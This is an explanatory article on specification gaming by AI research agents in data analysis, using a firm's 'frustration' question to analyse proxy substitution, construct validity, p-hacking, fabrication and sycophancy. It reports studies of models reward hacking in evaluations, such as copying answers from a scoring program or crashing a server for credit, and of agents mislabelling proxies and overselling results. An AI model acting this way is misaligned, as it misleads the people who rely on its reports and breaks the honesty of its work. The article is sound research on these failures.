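# Specification gaming by AI research agents in automated data analysis

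## Target concepts, measures and research agents

A research agent is a language model that plans a data analysis, writes and runs the code, reads the results and reports a conclusion, with little or no human help. People ask it questions in ordinary words, many of which don't specify a measure. For example, a manager may ask whether customers are "frustrated", or a scientist may ask whether one method is "better" than another. To compute an answer, the agent must turn the word into something it can measure, and it may choose a measure that is easy to obtain or gives an impressive score but misses what the person meant.

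This failure is a form of specification gaming. In the DeepMind article *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term for behavior that satisfies the literal objective without achieving what its author intended. Their example is a student who copies a classmate's answers to get a good homework mark instead of learning the material. The form relevant to data analysis is proxy substitution, in which the agent answers a question about a convenient stand-in and reports the answer as if it were about the original subject. People disagree about when this counts as gaming, because almost every analysis relies on stand-ins of some sort.

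Companies already use agents of this kind. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes one that works on OpenAI's internal data platform, where more than 3,500 people use some 70,000 datasets. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026) introduced an agent for other companies' staff, including people who would otherwise wait for a report or ask a colleague to run the analysis. One sample question in the announcement is which issues threaten renewals in the largest accounts, although a company database is unlikely to have a column that records such threats.

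### One run, from request to report

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, use "data agent" only for systems that work in several steps, where each step can depend on what the previous one returned. Their definition excludes a program that turns a question into a single query and stops.

The run begins with a request. Xu and colleagues give an example about taxi trips in New York: which pairs of pickup and drop-off areas are the most unreliable, meaning those with the largest gap between typical and worst-case travel times, and when does the variability occur? The agent also has access to the data and some tools. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), the tools were a Python session that kept its contents between steps, a command line and a file editor, and the agent had at most 250 messages or 60 minutes.

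Next the agent reads the names and types of the columns, samples some values and works out which tables belong together. OpenAI's agent can also consult notes that experts wrote about the tables and the code that produced them.

The agent then has to choose variables. The taxi request was unusually helpful because it included a definition of "unreliable", but it left "typical" and "worst-case" undefined. The agent's plan used the median trip time for "typical" and the 95th percentile, the time that 95 trips in 100 stay under, for "worst-case". The data don't force that choice. The 99th percentile would pick up rarer and longer delays, and a ratio of the two times would treat short and long routes more evenly than a difference does. Each of these options is reasonable, and each could produce a different list of unreliable routes.

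The agent now writes code, runs it and reads the output. If a result looks wrong, for example because a faulty join of two tables yields zero rows, it looks for the cause, changes the code and tries again. In their survey, Zhou and colleagues divide this work into perception, planning, execution, verification and repair, and stress that an agent moves back and forth among these stages as the data require. Such checks are good at catching breakdowns but much worse at catching what the survey calls a silent failure, in which the run ends without an error message but the output is semantically wrong, such as an average of the wrong column.

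The last step is the report. Bertran and colleagues required working code, a written account, a p-value and a verdict on whether the data supported the hypothesis. OpenAI's agent lists its assumptions and steps beside the answer and links to the query results. A reader who skips those sees "unreliable" in both the question and the conclusion, and may never learn that the agent used a percentile to measure it.

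Bertran and colleagues left their agents free to clean the data, transform variables, handle missing values, pick control variables and choose the statistical model, but they fixed the estimand, the exact quantity that an analysis sets out to estimate. For a dataset on soccer referees, it was the adjusted difference between dark-skinned and light-skinned players in the probability of a red card. Without a fixed estimand, two analysts who seem to disagree may have estimated different quantities. Office requests are less precise. Xu and colleagues remark that most questions are not clear enough to answer on the first attempt, and their agent asks for clarification when instructions are vague. If the user doesn't reply, the agent uses defaults. For a question about business growth with no dates, for example, it may assume the last seven or 30 days. A user would notice a wrong date range more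 easily than a wrong default definition of "growth".

### From a concept to a number

Social scientists have measured vague and disputed things for decades and have terms for the steps. In *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt a four-level framework from political science. The background concept is the full range of meanings people attach to a word. The systematized concept is one explicit definition that specifies which observable signs count. A measurement instrument is the procedure that produces values, such as a classifier, a scoring rule or a coding manual that people apply. The measurements are those values.

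Four processes connect the levels. Systematization narrows the background concept to a definition, operationalization builds an instrument from the definition, and application of the instrument to data produces measurements. In interrogation, the researcher then checks whether the instrument and its measurements are valid, and may return to an earlier level.

The word "protest" shows how much depends on the definition chosen near the top of this chain. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares the definitions in four coding manuals that researchers use. ACLED, a dataset on political violence and protest, requires at least three participants and excludes events at which the protesters are violent. The manual for ACE, a text-extraction program, requires "a large number" of people and counts riots. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which tracks protests in the United States,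 sets no minimum size and includes online protests. A news sentence about angry youths smashing shop windows therefore describes a protest under some manuals but not others, even if no coder makes a mistake. Halterman and Keith do not rank the definitions by accuracy, because each serves a purpose. For example, a researcher who suspects that large peaceful crowds embolden other opponents of a government has good reason to exclude violent events.

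In a conventional study, the researcher narrows the concept, and the people who label the documents expose gaps in the definition. When a case is borderline, they ask whether strikes count or how many people have to be there, and somebody has to write down an answer. A language model given only the word "protest" and a news article returns a plausible label without asking such questions. Halterman and Keith worry that this tempts analysts to skip the definition altogether.

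People also skipped this step before they had research agents. Wallach and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, cite a review of 445 tests for language models in which more than half used a contested definition or none at all. A research agent can skip the step in the middle of a run, when nobody is watching.

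In *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems*, Mahmud and Kandogan (2026) gave an agent 236 requests about finance, human resources and public safety, with descriptions of the data but no guidance on the subject matter. In 153 cases (65 percent), the agent's query ran without error but computed something other than what the request meant. For example, when asked for the most demanding job titles, the agent ranked titles by the number of postings. The percentage is a poor guide to current agents because the agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and wrote only one query per request, and because the researchers judged correctness by their own reading. The job-title case is still instructive because the agent treated "demanding" as "often advertised" without any person having decided that it should.

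The target concept is what the person asking wants to know about, before anyone has said how to measure it. In the case above, it is how demanding a job is. An operationalization is the rule that turns the target concept into a recorded value, or the act of choosing that rule. Wallach and colleagues use the word only for the step from an explicit definition to an instrument, but an agent often defines the concept and chooses the instrument in one step. A proxy is a measured quantity that an analyst uses in place of the target concept, such as the count of postings.

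### A firm asks about frustration

Suppose a firm updates its software, and a manager asks a research agent whether customers became more frustrated afterwards. The agent has the support desk's records, which contain the text of the messages, the number of replies in each exchange, the time taken to resolve each case, and star ratings from the few customers who left them.

The firm counts a customer as frustrated if the product kept them from doing something they were trying to do, and they lost patience or gave up because of it. This includes someone who writes "never mind, I'll do it by hand", but not someone who works politely through a long technical problem or someone who is furious about a price rise. The question is about customers who contacted support, and the firm needs the answer to decide whether to withdraw the update.

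None of this is in the request. The manager typed one word, which the firm never defined in writing, so the agent faces decisions that a human analyst would normally settle by talking to the manager.

| Level | In the firm's case | Who normally decides | Who decides in the agent's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything "frustrated" can mean | The manager, by picking the word | The manager |
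| Systematized concept | Blocked by the product, then lost patience or gave up | Manager and analyst together | The agent, unless it asks |
| Instrument | A rule for scoring each customer from the records | The analyst | The agent |
| Measurements | A value for each customer | Human coders or the analyst's code | The agent's code, or a model that it calls |

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. Researchers cannot observe a customer's true frustration directly, so they cannot check a frustration score against it. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review of AI-generated data in economics, return to a method that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955, which is to check whether the measure behaves as theory says the concept should. A frustration score should rise with things that frustration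 plausibly causes, such as cancelled subscriptions, and should not simply track things that only resemble frustration, such as long messages. No single check establishes validity, but each one rules out some candidate measures.

AI speeds up part of this work. An agent can draft twenty definitions of frustration in a minute and compute how each one behaves. Dell and Rambachan argue that usable measures are then no longer scarce, but that AI cannot supply a reason to prefer one, because the choice depends on theory and on knowledge of the setting. That may be too strong for an agent with access to a company's files. OpenAI's agent searches internal documents that include standard definitions of key metrics, which should help wherever somebody has written one, but would not help the firm with "frustrated".

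### When a proxy gives the right answer

A proxy can be crude and still give the right answer to a particular question. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, state exactly when. They write about experiments on training AI models, where the real experiment often costs too much and researchers measure a cheaper outcome, but the condition carries over to the firm. It starts from the definition of a treatment effect:

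$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset) \mid \psi]$$

The treatment $a$ is the change whose effect is being studied; for the firm, it is the update. The target outcome $y$ equals 1 for a frustrated customer and 0 for any other. The symbol $\psi$ (psi) is the setting in which the change takes place. For König and colleagues, this is the recipe for training a model; for the firm, it is the product, the customers and the support desk, apart from the update. The symbol $\emptyset$ means "no change", so $y(a)$ is the outcome with the update and $y(\emptyset)$ is the outcome without it. $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, here the average over customers, and the vertical bar means "given". The effect $\tau$ (tau) is the amount by which the update raised the share of frustrated customers.

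Now let $y'$ be a proxy outcome. König and colleagues count it as construct-valid for this treatment, outcome and setting if and only if

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \tau(a, y'; \psi)$$

The condition is that the treatment has the same effect on the proxy as on the target outcome. It either holds or fails, and it is narrower than general construct validity because it concerns effects, not levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of customers would have been frustrated without the update and 16 percent were with it, an effect of 6 percentage points. A proxy that flags 25 percent without the update and 31 percent with it meets the condition, because it flags 15 percentage points too many in both cases and the excess cancels. A proxy that flags 10 percent in both cases fails, even though its level without the update is exactly right. Testing a measure on old messages is therefore not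 enough, since it doesn't show whether the update changes the measure by the same amount as the target.

The equality also assumes a common scale. An effect on a one-to-five star rating cannot equal an effect on a share of customers until someone converts the rating, and the choice of conversion also needs justification. An agent cannot verify the equality from the proxy alone, because the left-hand side contains $y$, so someone has to measure the target outcome directly in at least some cases.

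Even with a perfect measure, the firm would still need to establish what the update caused. The term $y(\emptyset)$ is what would have happened in the same weeks without the update, and the firm can infer this from last month's records only if nothing else changed in the meantime. Releasing the update to a random half of the customers would solve this problem, but it would not fix a bad measure.

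König and colleagues set aside the prior question of whether $y$ itself captures the concept. In their field, that means whether a score on MMLU, a widely used test for language models, reflects general reasoning ability. For the firm, it means whether "lost patience or gave up" is what the manager meant by frustration. If the agent starts from a different definition, its proxy can satisfy the equation exactly and still not measure what the manager asked about.

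## When using a proxy counts as gaming

Suppose the firm's agent counts a customer as frustrated if their support exchange had more than five replies. The reply count is already a column in the records, so the rule takes one line of code. The agent then reports that the update made customers more frustrated. By "frustrated", the firm meant customers who were blocked by the product and lost patience or gave up. The rule includes patient customers with long technical problems and misses anyone who gave up after a single reply.

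This looks like gaming, but every measure of frustration relies on some proxy, so using one can't be the fault. The charge rests on four premises:

1. The request had an intended meaning.
2. The measure falls outside what that meaning allows.
3. The agent chose the measure because it was easy to obtain or scored well.
4. The report presents the result as a finding about the target concept.

A case counts as proxy substitution only if it meets four conditions. First, the request had an intended meaning that the agent could miss. Second, that meaning did not allow the measure the agent used; otherwise, the agent made an ordinary measurement choice. Third, the agent chose the measure because it was convenient or gave a good score, since a wrong choice made for other reasons is a different kind of mistake. Fourth, the report does not state plainly what the agent measured, because readers are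 not misled if they are told that the agent counted long exchanges.

### What the request allows

Many concepts have no single correct measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of socioeconomic status, which depends on income, wealth, education and occupation. Researchers can combine these in many ways. Fairness is harder to measure because people also disagree about what it means. Jacobs and Wallach regard disagreements about meaning as disputes over values, which mathematics can hide but not settle. If people disagree in this way about what "frustrated" means, perhaps the manager's request had no definite meaning that the agent could have missed.

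However, even when a concept has many legitimate measures, some measures are still wrong. Income alone is a poor measure of socioeconomic status because an artist with a large fortune and small earnings would score low. Jacobs and Wallach also discuss models that select American patients for programs offering extra medical help. The programs were meant for the patients with the greatest care needs, but many of the models used the cost of care as a proxy for need. Patients who have trouble getting care cost less than equally sick patients who get it easily, and Black patients had trouble more often. Only 18 percent of the patients selected by one model were Black, a lower share than one would expect given large racial gaps in health. People can disagree about what "need" includes, but being unable to see a doctor doesn't reduce a patient's need for care.

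Dell and Rambachan compare the choice of a measure to partial identification in econometrics, where each assumption narrows the range of possible answers without reducing it to one. In the firm's case, a measure of frustration should capture people who gave up early, and it shouldn't rise just because a problem was technically complicated. The reply count fails both checks, but several other definitions would pass, and the agent could reasonably use any of them.

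The purpose of the request narrows the range further. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) borrows a distinction between systems that follow an order literally, systems that apply common sense to it, and systems that model what the person wants. A literal-minded agent might count every message containing the word "frustrated". An agent with common sense would exclude "I was frustrated with my old software, but this is great". An agent that considered the manager's purpose would also exclude customers who were furious about a price rise, because withdrawing the update wouldn't change the price.

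Some requests are so vague that they rule out almost nothing, such as a manager asking for "anything interesting". Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) faced a similar problem with the eight tests of gaming they built for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They concede that hidden ambiguities may have left models unsure which behavior was correct, but they point out that at least one model rarely gamed in most of the tests, which suggests that a model could work out what they wanted. The firm could run a similar check by giving the same request to several agents or human analysts. If some of them choose a measure that the manager accepts, the request was probably clear enough.

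### Why the agent chose the measure

The premise about motive is the hardest to establish, and some organizations do without it. NIST, the US standards institute, does so in its guidance on evaluations in which a program grades AI models' attempts at tasks. Its definition of cheating doesn't require a model to break an explicit rule or to understand that its solution was unwelcome. NIST writes that it is "the violation of the evaluator's intent, not the question of the model's, that matters".

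An unintended solution spoils the measurement regardless of what produced it. Hamin and Edelman, writing for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describe a security test in which models had to exploit a particular vulnerability. Some models instead crashed the server with a generic attack, and the grader gave them credit. At least 4.8 percent of the logs contained such successes, which do not show whether the model could exploit the vulnerability.

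How evaluators score such cases can greatly change a result. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither number reliable.

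Other evaluators also ask what the model understood. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as a shortcut that is outside a task's scope or against its rules, which does not necessarily imply deceptive intent. When AISI questioned models afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood what the task allowed. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that models often do understand. In one task, OpenAI's o3 planned to copy an answer from the scoring program instead of computing it. When asked whether this fit the user's intention, it said no all ten times, although on some other tasks it reliably said yes.

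NIST's criterion is enough for the manager to decide what to do with the finding. If the reply count doesn't measure frustration, the manager should reject the conclusion, whatever led the agent to it. But the criterion works less well as a definition of gaming outside evaluations. In an evaluation, the grader rejects most mistakes, so an unintended solution that passes is already unusual. The firm has no grader, and a manager may accept any plausible number. Unless the definition also considers motive, an agent that misread a column label would count as having gamed the request.

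The motive doesn't have to be conscious. "The agent chose the measure because it was easy" can mean that it would have chosen differently if another measure had been just as easy, and researchers can test that. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did something similar in a test where a model handled customer support and had to send every customer a link for rating its performance. Some customers were friendly and others hostile. The researchers compared how often the model left out the link:

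$$g = \max\bigl(0,\; P(\text{omit} \mid \text{hostile}) - P(\text{omit} \mid \text{friendly})\bigr)$$

Here $g$ is the gaming rate, and each $P$ is the share of conversations of that type in which the model omitted the link. A model that omits the link equally often in hostile and friendly conversations gets 0. A model that omits it in 40 percent of hostile conversations and 10 percent of friendly ones gets 0.3, because it has been avoiding bad ratings.

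The firm could run its agent many times on two versions of the records. One would include a column with the reply count. In the other, the agent would have to count replies itself, but a column of careful human judgments about frustration would be available. If the agent switched to the human judgments, it probably used the reply count in the first version because it was convenient. If it still counted replies, it may have sincerely taken long exchanges as a sign of frustration, and a clearer definition might fix that. The comparison shows how the agent tends to behave across runs, so it can make a motive more or less likely in a single report but can't prove it.

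### What the report claims

If the agent discloses its proxy, using it may be a limitation of the analysis rather than gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues made this distinction in one of their tests. A model had to complete a set of tasks, but the file for one of them, an article to summarize, was empty. An automatic check accepted any answer in the right format. The researchers counted an invented summary as gaming only if the model did not say in its answer that the task description was missing.

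The definition that Hamin and Edelman use has no exemption for disclosure. A model that crashes the server and admits it has still received credit for a skill it didn't demonstrate. This definition suits automatic grading, which records only the score. An exemption suits cases where a manager reads the model's honest account and can adjust what they believe.

For disclosure of a proxy to work, it has to be part of the conclusion itself. An agent that writes "Customers became more frustrated" and explains the reply count in an appendix is still making a claim about frustration. It would disclose the limitation by writing "Exchanges with more than five replies became more common, but the records don't show whether these customers were frustrated". *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study in which agents carried out many nearly identical training runs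 and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection, and a passing mention would not have told a reader that the result depended on it.

Misleading reports seem to be common. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) used language models to audit 300 runs by research agents for 14 kinds of integrity violation. Manipulated reporting and inflated claims about the contribution made up 57.6 percent of the 3,964 violations found. On a separate set of runs annotated by experts, about 87 percent of the auditors' findings were correct, so some of these violations are false alarms. The 57.6 percent also covers all kinds of misreporting, not only reports that misdescribe a measure.

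An agent can mislead in its report even when the measure is good. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of 8,600 transcripts of coding agents at work, treats "overselling success" as a separate type of misbehavior. If the firm's agent measured frustration well in a sample of 30 customers and then reported with certainty that frustration had risen across the whole customer base, it would be overselling its result without having substituted a proxy.

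### Related failures

Several other failures can leave the manager with the same wrong belief, but they need different remedies. Proxy substitution is most easily confused with honest operationalization, which is not a failure. For example, the agent might read the messages, count customers who described being blocked and then gave up, and state this rule beside the result. Another analyst might prefer to include customers who complained bitterly but kept trying, and the request allows either measure.

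A coding error produces numbers that don't follow the chosen definition. Dell and Rambachan distinguish construct validity from observational validity, which is whether a procedure correctly implements the chosen definition. The firm's agent makes a coding error if it defines frustration well but a faulty date filter puts half of the customers from before the update into the group from after it. Correcting the filter solves that problem, but if the agent uses reply count as a proxy for frustration, correcting a bug in the count only produces a more accurate count of long exchanges.

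*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a researcher who p-hacks in search of a publishable result, trying one defensible analysis after another until a result is statistically significant (unlikely if there were no real effect) and then reporting only that one. The firm's agent would be p-hacking if it tried ten acceptable definitions of frustration and reported only the one that showed a significant rise. If the tests were independent and each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 percent. Each measure could be valid, and the fault would lie in hiding the search. Substituting a proxy differs from p-hacking in that an agent can do it on its first attempt, without any search.

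Fabrication means reporting a result that no analysis produced, as when the agent states that 16 percent of customers were frustrated without computing anything. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems' academic integrity, includes less blatant cases, in which a system fills in missing values and reports its conclusions as if the data were complete. The firm's agent could do this with the star ratings, which most customers never gave.

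A real number can also have the wrong label. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims in 18 papers by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did appear in the agents' files, but they belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The sample comes from a single benchmark, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. The firm's agent would make this mistake if it reported the March figure as April's. Proxy substitution also attaches a real number to the wrong description, but it is harder to catch by tracing the number to its source, because the reply count comes from the right customers in the right weeks and the records fully support it.

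Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If the manager says they hope the update went well, a sycophantic agent might report less frustration than it found, or it might keep the number but soften the wording. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes these as shifts in factual claims and shifts in tone. An agent that counts replies for convenience would give the same answer whatever the manager hoped for.

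Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues regard sycophancy as a form of specification gaming, while *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes it as a separate, related failure. The two can also occur together, as when an agent chooses the reply count because it shows the improvement the manager wants.

Deliberate sabotage requires an aim to mislead or do damage. A sabotaging agent would know which customers the firm meant and choose the reply count to keep a harmful update in place. If the reply count revealed the harm, the saboteur would look for another measure, while an agent trying only to save effort would still use the reply count.

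Even careful auditors struggle to apply such labels. Siow and colleagues scored their system with F1, which combines the share of its findings that were correct with the share of real violations it found. The system scored 85.2 percent for spotting the same violations as human experts, but 12.7 points lower when it also had to classify them by type as the experts did.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the agent reports that the average support message grew by eleven words after the update, and adds that message length doesn't measure frustration. This isn't proxy substitution, because the agent disclosed the gap. The report is still useless to a manager who has to decide whether to withdraw the update, and the agent should have asked how to define frustration or read some messages. The report may even be specification gaming in the wider sense if the firm checks only that each report contains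 a number and a paragraph on limitations, because the agent would then have passed the check without doing the job.

The original problem returns if the wording changes slightly to "Frustration, as measured by message length, increased," which names the proxy but still claims that frustration increased. One way to test such a sentence is to replace the concept with a plain description of the measure and see whether the advice still makes sense. Here, the advice would be to withdraw an update because messages had become eleven words longer, which few managers would do.

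A bad proxy can also give the right answer by luck. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the update raises the share of frustrated customers from 10 to 16 percent. It also adds an automatic follow-up message to support exchanges, which raises the share with more than five replies from 20 to 26 percent. Both effects are 6 percentage points, so the proxy meets König and colleagues' requirement that the effects be equal. But the reply count rose because of the automatic messages, so it still lacks construct validity in their general sense, which requires it to reflect the concept in the manager's question.

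The match makes the agent's answer correct, but the agent could not have known about it from the reply count alone. If the firm later removed the automatic message, the reply count would fall while customers remained just as frustrated. The second premise should therefore depend on what the agent had reason to expect of the measure. By that standard, the agent gamed the request but did no harm this time. METR made a similar decision about agents that tried to read answers they wrongly believed the task had stored. It counted the attempts as reward hacking, its term for this kind of cheating, but acknowledged that the label was debatable because no answers existed.

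A proxy's good track record would be a better defense than luck, but it has limits too. König and colleagues discuss methods that estimate an AI model's score on a large benchmark from a small subset of the questions. These estimates fail for the best-performing models, so a developer who relied on them could overlook the best model.

In the last case, the agent improves on what the firm asked for. Suppose the firm has an official "frustration score", the share of ratings with one or two stars, and the manager asks for this quarter's figure. Few customers leave ratings, so the agent reads every message and reports the share of customers who were blocked and gave up. This takes more work and measures frustration better, so neither the second nor the third premise holds. But it isn't the official score, and comparing it with last quarter's score would be meaningless.

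Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, but know of no objective way to separate the good ones from the bad. At one end is a robot that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one but instead flipped the red block over, because its reward depended on the height of the block's bottom face. At the other end is Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which surprised human experts and proved pivotal in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. AISI's definition gives a clearer answer for some requests. If the manager's instructions required the star ratings and prohibited any other measure, replacing the ratings would break the rules, however good the replacement.

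An agent that replaces a metric whenever it believes people would approve has taken over a decision that belonged to them. A practical reason to be strict about this is that the agent can argue for a bad substitution as confidently as for a good one. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a benchmark in which 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, which suggests that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A written justification is therefore weak evidence that a new metric is an improvement.

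The agent can avoid most of the difficulty by reporting the official score as requested, along with its own figure and an explanation of why the two differ. If it reports only its own figure under the official name, it misleads the manager, even though that figure measures frustration better. With both figures, the manager can still compare the official score with last quarter's and decide whether the firm should stop using star ratings.

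## Substituting an available variable for the one that was meant

An agent can substitute a proxy by swapping a single variable. In the firm's case, the manager asks whether customers became more frustrated after the update, and the agent answers with the average number of replies per ticket (the support desk's record of one customer's problem). Most of the steps leading to the swap are ordinary parts of an analysis.

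The request doesn't define "frustrated". The agent lists the columns and checks each one's data type and missing values, without asking the manager what counts as frustration. The star ratings are numeric, but most tickets don't have one. Every ticket has message text, but the agent would have to read it and decide which customers were frustrated. The agent averages the reply count, which is numeric and complete. The count is also a plausible measure, since people who have to write back repeatedly are often annoyed. The average is 3.0 before the update and 3.9 after it. In its report, the agent returns to the manager's word and writes that customer frustration rose 30 percent.

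The arithmetic is correct, because 0.9 is 30 percent of 3.0. But suppose a new rule took effect on the same day as the update, requiring support staff to send a confirmation when they receive a customer's message. If they send one on 90 of every 100 tickets, the confirmations add 0.9 to the average and account for the whole increase. Suppose also that 10 percent of customers were frustrated in both periods. A manager who reads the report might think the share had risen to 13 percent, and might withdraw an update that did no harm.

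If the agent had written "Replies per ticket rose from 3.0 to 3.9", a manager who knew about the confirmations could have explained the rise at once. The agent wrote "frustration" instead, so the manager has no reason to think of the confirmations. Looking up the number in the agent's files wouldn't reveal the mislabeling either, because 3.9 is there. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried a check that only looked for a reported value somewhere in an agent's output, and it accepted 87 to 95 percent of the mislabeled numbers.

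Something similar happened in a climate analysis. Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, catalogued 28 incidents involving research agents that their group operates. They also describe a run in which the software took a climate model's output for the future, subtracted a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a model), and interpreted the difference as climate change. The standard method is to subtract the same model's simulation of the past. Writing $F$ for the future output, $R$ for the reanalysis and $H$ for the model's own simulation of the past, the difference is

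$$F - R = (F - H) + (H - R)$$

The term $F - H$ is the change the model projects. The term $H - R$ is the model's systematic error relative to the reanalysis, which would exist even if the climate never changed. In the firm's case, the confirmations correspond to $H - R$. Both climate datasets were correct and properly documented, and nobody noticed the mistake until a review.

### How often agents swap variables

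Mahmud and Kandogan give a rough count. Of 236 queries, 153 ran but missed the meaning of the request, and they sorted these 153 into five classes.

| What went wrong | Share of failures | Request | What the agent computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary cutoff for a comparative word | 28% | Severe collisions | Collisions with at least 10 people injured |
| Process reduced to a single moment | 26% | Sustained negative balance | Any balance below zero |
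| Official definition ignored | 19% | Reportable transactions | Transactions above 50,000 |
| Count or identifier treated as evidence of something else | 14% | Most demanding job titles | Titles with the most postings |
| Derived quantity built wrongly | about 13% | Highest fatality rate | Most deaths in total |

The job-title class is the closest to the firm's reply count, and it contains only about 21 cases. The fatality example also swaps one variable for another. An intersection with 4 deaths in 400 collisions would outrank one with 2 deaths in 20, although the second has ten times the fatality rate. Even if every failure in the fatality example's class were a swap, the two classes would total about 41 of the 236 requests. In most of the other failures, the agent applied the wrong rule to a relevant column.

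The overall failure rate was similar on requests that other people had written, at 19 of 31 in one set and 88 of 130 in another. But all of these figures are counts of mismatches between a request and a query. They don't show that the agent chose a column because it was convenient, and this agent could not ask what the user meant.

### Questions the agent doesn't ask

An agent that can ask for clarification may not do so. *ConDABench* (2025), a test of conversational data analysis, gives the example of a user who asks for "the growth rate". A human analyst would probably ask whether the user means revenue or customers, and over what period, but a language model tends to pick one reading, such as last year's revenue growth, and answer without mentioning the others.

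A model may substitute a variable without asking even when it can recognize that the question is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. When asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80 percent. When asked to answer the questions, the same models typically answered more than 95 percent of the time. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5 percent of the ambiguous questions.

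The gap is probably smaller than it looks from those numbers, because many of the models also labeled clear questions as ambiguous. A model that calls nearly everything ambiguous will correctly label most of the ambiguous questions without understanding them. The models are also old, with none newer than the GPT-4.1 generation. Still, they asked even fewer questions when Su and Cardie gave them relevant Wikipedia passages, and a database full of complete columns could have the same effect in data analysis by making a question look answerable when its meaning is still unclear.

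A newer model asks questions much more often, but it stops before it has asked about every ambiguity. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, gave a database agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 a simulated user who could answer its questions. In one set of 171 requests, each request had an average of 3.6 ambiguities, and the agent asked about 2.6 of them. It got 74.3 percent of the answers right, compared with 22.8 percent when it had to write the query immediately.

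The researchers then told the agent to list its questions before asking any. It planned an average of 4.1 questions per request but asked only 3.3. It often wrote the query after a few replies, or after finding more evidence in the database, without asking the rest. About one request in ten ended in a wrong answer with at least one ambiguity that the agent hadn't raised. Lack of skill at writing queries doesn't explain these errors well, because Li and colleagues had kept only requests that the agent could solve once it had all the clarifications. Some correct answers also relied on guesses that happened to match what the user wanted, so the accuracy figure doesn't reflect the full problem.

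### Vague questions to deep research agents

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how omitting details from a question affects the answers of deep research agents, which search the web and the scientific literature and write long reports with citations. These agents don't choose database columns, but they too have to decide what a term means when the question doesn't define it.

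To find out what people omit, the researchers collected questions that three junior researchers had asked such an agent over two weeks and then rewritten because the answer disappointed them. In 176 cases, the final version added information, usually the scope of the question (such as a period, place or population), a precise technical term, or a preference about the answer.

Wen and colleagues then created 1,922 vaguer versions of questions from three existing benchmarks by removing the same kinds of information. Some versions lacked one kind of information, and others lacked every kind the original had contained. Three agents answered both the complete and the vaguer questions. Two of them, DR Tulu and Tongyi-DR, are fairly small models trained for this work, and the third was GPT-5.4 with search tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored every answer by how well it met the needs expressed in the complete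 question.

When all of this information was missing from a question, average scores fell by 26 to 65 percent, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Missing scope and missing technical terms lowered scores more than missing preferences did. The share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly, but the agents were often answering a different question from the one intended.

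For example, one question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients coughing up blood from their lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Losing detail didn't always lower the score. In a question about treating a mineral to purify biogas, the researchers replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent". The agent discussed the original materials anyway, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

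A lower score is not in itself evidence of bad behavior, since no agent could infer from the word "bleeding" that the user was thinking of tonsils. But an agent can ask, or tell the reader which meaning it chose. GPT-5.4 mini sorted the responses by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and went on, or showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 192. Wen and colleagues give the results separately for each agent, benchmark and kind of omission. Weighting these by the number of questions gives approximate totals for the 1,922 vaguer versions:

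| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | No sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | under 1% | 17% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 9% | 14% | 77% |
| Tongyi-DR | under 1% | 8% | 91% |

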